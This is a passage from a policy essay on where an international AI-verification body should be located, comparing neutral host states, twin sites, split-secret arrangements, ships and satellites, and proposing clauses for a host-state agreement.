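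Armed forces might refuse to reveal where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest housing those computers in shipping containers, though they call the idea highly speculative. Engineers from both sides would inspect a container at a joint facility and seal it. Its owner could then take it anywhere while it reported electronically that the seal was intact. One danger is that a rival could cause a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's location from when its sensors reacted.

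They think work on a neutral centre could plausibly start immediately, despite unsolved security problems. They see the feasibility of such a centre as a major crux for AI verification.

### Other proposals and the missing address

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty that would leave most of the hardware where it is. Within 120 days, each country would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that it declares and opens to inspection. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal.

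This avoids sending a company's secrets to a third country for routine checks, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. But a new technical body could demand copies of models during and after training, and it would need somewhere to store them. The article that creates the body does not specify its seat, and the article on training leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The host state could end up with dozens of companies' models on its territory.

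Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, and would let countries import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. A host would then have a strong reason not to interfere with the verifier, because it could lose its chip supply. This incentive would be weaker for China, which makes its own chips and would see the rule as an extension of American export controls.

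Amodo lists claims that verification tools might check, such as that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, but does not discuss where the checking would happen. The location may be simple to choose for that claim, because a device on the data centre's own network could do most of the checking. It is harder to choose for a claim about which data a company used for training, because someone has to examine the data.

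### What the two governments have agreed

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they warned in a letter that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they believed that the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist. They went to the government because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals, according to Fortune (2026), so the companies want neutral verification that applies to everyone at once.

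They asked for tools rather than a building, and asked only one of the two rivals. China would have reason to distrust hardware whose design American agencies had paid for. Designing the hardware jointly from the start would take longer but could avoid years of argument over whether to accept it.

Talks between the governments have been much more modest. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race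 with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

In Shenzhen later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A shared verifier could do little to check compliance. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons among the hardest to verify, and expect only limited progress even after five years of serious effort.

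MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks limited to technical experts exchanging methods without bargaining, and they oppose any attempt to turn the dialogue into arms control. They point to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to trade disputes. Their view of what the talks can achieve now is reasonable, but exchanging methods could still help prepare for a verifier, because engineers who have compared tests and hardware will find it easier to agree on a site's equipment later.

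### Seven ways to place it

The table applies the four powers of a host to each option, with supply as a fifth test.

| Option | Enter and read | Stop the work | Keep people out | End the arrangement | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral state | Host could try, perhaps for an ally | Host can | Host can refuse either side | Host can, within treaty limits | Parts pass through the host, and the best chips are American |
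| One rival's soil | Host has a strong motive | Host can, when it suits | Host can exclude the other rival | Host can | Easy for the host, risky for the guest |
| Twin sites, one on each rival's soil | Each can try at its own site | Each can stop one site | Each can, but risks retaliation | Either can | Each can supply its own site |
| Equipment inside each inspected data centre | Host may learn how the tests work | Each can disconnect it, but visibly | Each can, but risks retaliation | Either can | Needs little |
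| Several sites with divided keys | Several hosts must combine | Several hosts must act | A refusal affects one site | One exit leaves the rest | Needs several sets of chips |
| A ship | Flag state can board | Flag state or a port can | Flag state or a port can | Flag state can end the registration | Needs ports for fuel and parts |
| A satellite | Hard to reach, but uses radio links | Controller can switch it off, and a rival could destroy it | Nobody can visit | State of registry keeps jurisdiction | Repairs are impractical |

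A single site in one rival's territory is the worst option on land, because the other side would have nothing similar to threaten in return if the host interfered.

Twin sites at least give each side something to lose. From 1988 to 2001, under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah. Either government could have expelled the other's inspectors but would have expected to lose its own. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union. But those inspectors mainly watched what left the factory gates, and AI inspectors would need to see much more.

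Twin AI sites would work best if each examined only its host country's models. American models would then stay in the United States and Chinese models in China, with staff from both countries at each site. If each site held a full copy of everything, each government would have the other's secrets within reach.

Equipment inside the data centres leaves the model where it already is, and disconnecting the equipment would be obvious within seconds. Its main weakness is that the inspected company and its government have years of physical access to it. It is best for simple, continuous measurements, such as checking whether the chips are training a model. A neutral centre could run the secret tests and settle disputed cases.

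Putting the verifier on a ship would replace the host state with a flag state. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. In port, the port's government also has power over it. A ship could generate 7 megawatts itself and sail away from an unfriendly coast, but it would need fuel and spare parts, and either rival's navy could follow or board it.

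A verifier in space would face the same legal difficulty, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves jurisdiction over a satellite with the state that registers it. The practical problems are worse. The International Space Station's solar panels produce about 100 kilowatts, and a 7-megawatt centre would need about seventy times as much. Inspectors also couldn't open a suspicious server in orbit. Satellites are more useful for observing undeclared data centres, which a government can do without anyone's permission.

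### The chances of a stoppage and a leak

The main risk with CERN's two hosts was a stoppage. A verifier also holds secrets that a host might read. Suppose that, over the life of an agreement, each host has a 10% chance of stopping its site and a 5% chance of reading the secrets there, and that hosts act independently. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Arrangement | Chance that the verifier stops | Chance of a leak |
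|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | 5% |
| Two sites, each with a full copy | 1% | 9.75% |
| A secret split between two sites, both needed | 19% | 0.25% |
| A secret split among three sites, any two enough | 2.8% | About 0.7% |

With two full copies, the work stops only if both hosts act (0.1 × 0.1, or 1%), but a leak at either site is enough to expose the secret (1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%). If the secret is split between the two sites, either host can stop the work, but a leak must occur at both to expose the secret. With three sites, the verifier stops only if at least two hosts act, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula with 5% in place of 10% gives the chance of a leak, about 0.7%.

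The three-site arrangement has a lower risk of both a leak and a stoppage than a single site. Compared with two full copies, it has a much lower risk of a leak but a slightly higher risk of a stoppage. On these figures, the members should prefer two full copies only if they consider a stoppage more than about five times as bad as a leak. That seems unlikely for a company's model, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

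Splitting a secret protects it best in storage, because the verifier has to join two of the pieces to examine a model. Methods exist for computing on a secret without joining the pieces, but they slow the work enormously. The 0.7% figure therefore fits an archive better than a busy data centre.

Real hosts would not be independent either. An American threat of sanctions could pressure all three hosts at once, and a war between the rivals could make every host want the verifier gone. Allies may share intelligence. If the sites use identical chips, one hidden flaw could leave them all vulnerable.

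Suppose half of each host's risk comes from a shared cause of this kind. The chance that the three-site verifier stops then rises from 2.8% to about 5.8%, and the chance of a leak from 0.7% to about 2.7%. Both risks are still lower than with one site, but most of what remains comes from the shared cause, so a fourth or fifth host would hardly reduce it. The members would gain more by choosing three hosts with different allies, electricity grids and equipment suppliers.

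### Possible hosts

Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, and both rivals are used to meeting in Geneva. But it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Moscow then rejected it as a go-between with Ukraine, saying it was no longer neutral. China might draw the same conclusion in a crisis over Taiwan. China would also remember Crypto AG, a Swiss encryption-machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned for decades. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993.

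Austria has the best legal record, because its agreement with the IAEA limits the host's powers more than CERN's or ITER's does. Its constitution commits it to military neutrality, and it has hosted rival powers' inspectors for almost seventy years. But as an EU member, it must apply the sanctions that member states agree on, which already target some Chinese companies. It can veto new sanctions, which need unanimity, but other members would press it not to. Austria and Switzerland also share the European power grid, so using both would give a verifier less independence than one might expect from two separate countries.

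Singapore has good relations with both rivals, but it is closer to the American armed forces, whose warships use its naval base under an agreement that runs until 2035. Singapore usually applies only sanctions that the UN Security Council has approved, though it made a rare exception for Russia in 2022. Its power supply is a weak point. More than nine-tenths of its electricity comes from imported gas, and it restricted new data centres for several years, partly to save energy. It could easily supply 7 megawatts, but it could not easily power a site for joint training.

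The United Arab Emirates has the most capacity for a very large centre. It has plenty of gas and nuclear power and is planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American companies. It did not join Western sanctions on Russia, and it has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. But it hosts American forces, and the United States has already used its control of technology as leverage there. In 2023, the Emirati AI company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its relations with American partners. The region is also dangerous. In 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in nearby Qatar, and Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha while Qatar was mediating between them.

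All four countries depend on the United States for the best chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export limits that exempted 18 close partners, but none of these four. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, before most of it took effect. Still, the plan shows how an American government might treat a neutral host, and choosing a different country would not remove that risk.

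For a single small centre, Austria looks slightly better than Switzerland on law and slightly worse on sanctions. Three sites in Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates would spread the risk better than three in European states, although the Emirates would add some danger of attack.

China already has an AI organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Its stated purpose of promoting international cooperation and governance does not give it a mandate to inspect anyone. According to Brookings, China's recent diplomacy shows an ambition to build an alternative institutional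 structure for AI governance.

Shanghai would be a poor place for the only shared verifier, for the same reasons as New York or Virginia. It could host one of two paired verifiers, with the other in the United States. The new organisation could also help bring in countries that distrust American-led bodies, while a separate institution handled the secrets.

### What a host agreement should contain

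Harack and colleagues take no position on whether verification needs an international institution. A verifier would need legal personality to sign a host-state agreement, though. The most important clauses might provide that:

1. The host, both rivals and the verifier all sign, so that each rival can bring a claim against the host directly.
2. Host officials enter only with consent from representatives of both rivals. Firefighters can enter at once, but guards accompany them, and engineers from both sides check the machines afterwards.
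3. The host may not intercept communications, measure signals from the equipment or tamper with deliveries, and it must report anyone else it catches doing so.
4. The host provides two separate power connections and treats the site like a hospital in a shortage. It can cut the power only to prevent immediate danger to life, and for no more than 24 hours unless a tribunal agrees.
5. Inspectors receive five-year visas in advance, whatever the host's relations with their governments. The host must persuade the tribunal before it cancels one.
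6. Any other security measure needs a written reason, which goes to both rivals immediately, and it lapses after 72 hours unless the tribunal extends it.
7. The host and all members exempt the verifier, its staff and its suppliers from sanctions, and exempt agreed equipment from export controls.
8. The host can end the agreement only once a replacement site is working. Chips then return to the state that supplied them, and records go only to both rivals together.
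9. A standing tribunal, which the parties appoint before the site opens, decides urgent disputes within three days.

The eighth clause would probably be the hardest for a host to accept. A small country might fear becoming a target in a war, as some of CERN's opponents in Geneva did, and the rivals could delay a replacement for years. A compromise would let the host demand in an emergency that the secrets be removed within a week, while the building and its staff remained. This is much less dangerous to the members than giving the host a right to enter and take control. For the United States, the seventh clause would be harder to accept, because Congress would have to give up some control over sanctions and exports.

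The host should also have something to lose. The members could pay it a fee at the end of each year and withhold the fee if the tribunal found a serious breach. This might discourage an opportunistic government, but it would not stop one that faced a threat to its survival.

### If a state simply walks away

The strongest states can leave any agreement, so one might object that a verifier's location hardly matters. Moving the IAEA from Vienna to another city, for example, would not have stopped North Korea from expelling its inspectors in December 2002, announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and testing a bomb in October 2006.

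This is largely right about a government that has already decided to leave, but a good site can still affect how much warning the others get and how much the departing state keeps. North Korea expelled the inspectors almost four years before the test, which gave other governments warning. With AI, the warning would probably be much shorter, because a country with a large stock of chips could start a forbidden training run on the day it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own plan, which lets countries keep their chips.

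Placing some of those chips abroad would slow the departing state. If a country kept a fifth of its computing power at a neutral site and lost it on leaving, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take 125. If it kept half there, the run would take 200 days. The others could use the extra time to negotiate, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. Neither rival is likely to put half its computing power in another country soon, and a small verification centre would cause almost no delay.

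The objection is weaker for a government that has not decided whether to keep to the limit. Many states would comply if they were confident that their rival was complying too, and would break the limit if they suspected cheating. If the verifier stopped reporting because its host had a dispute with one member, such a state could withdraw over a false suspicion.
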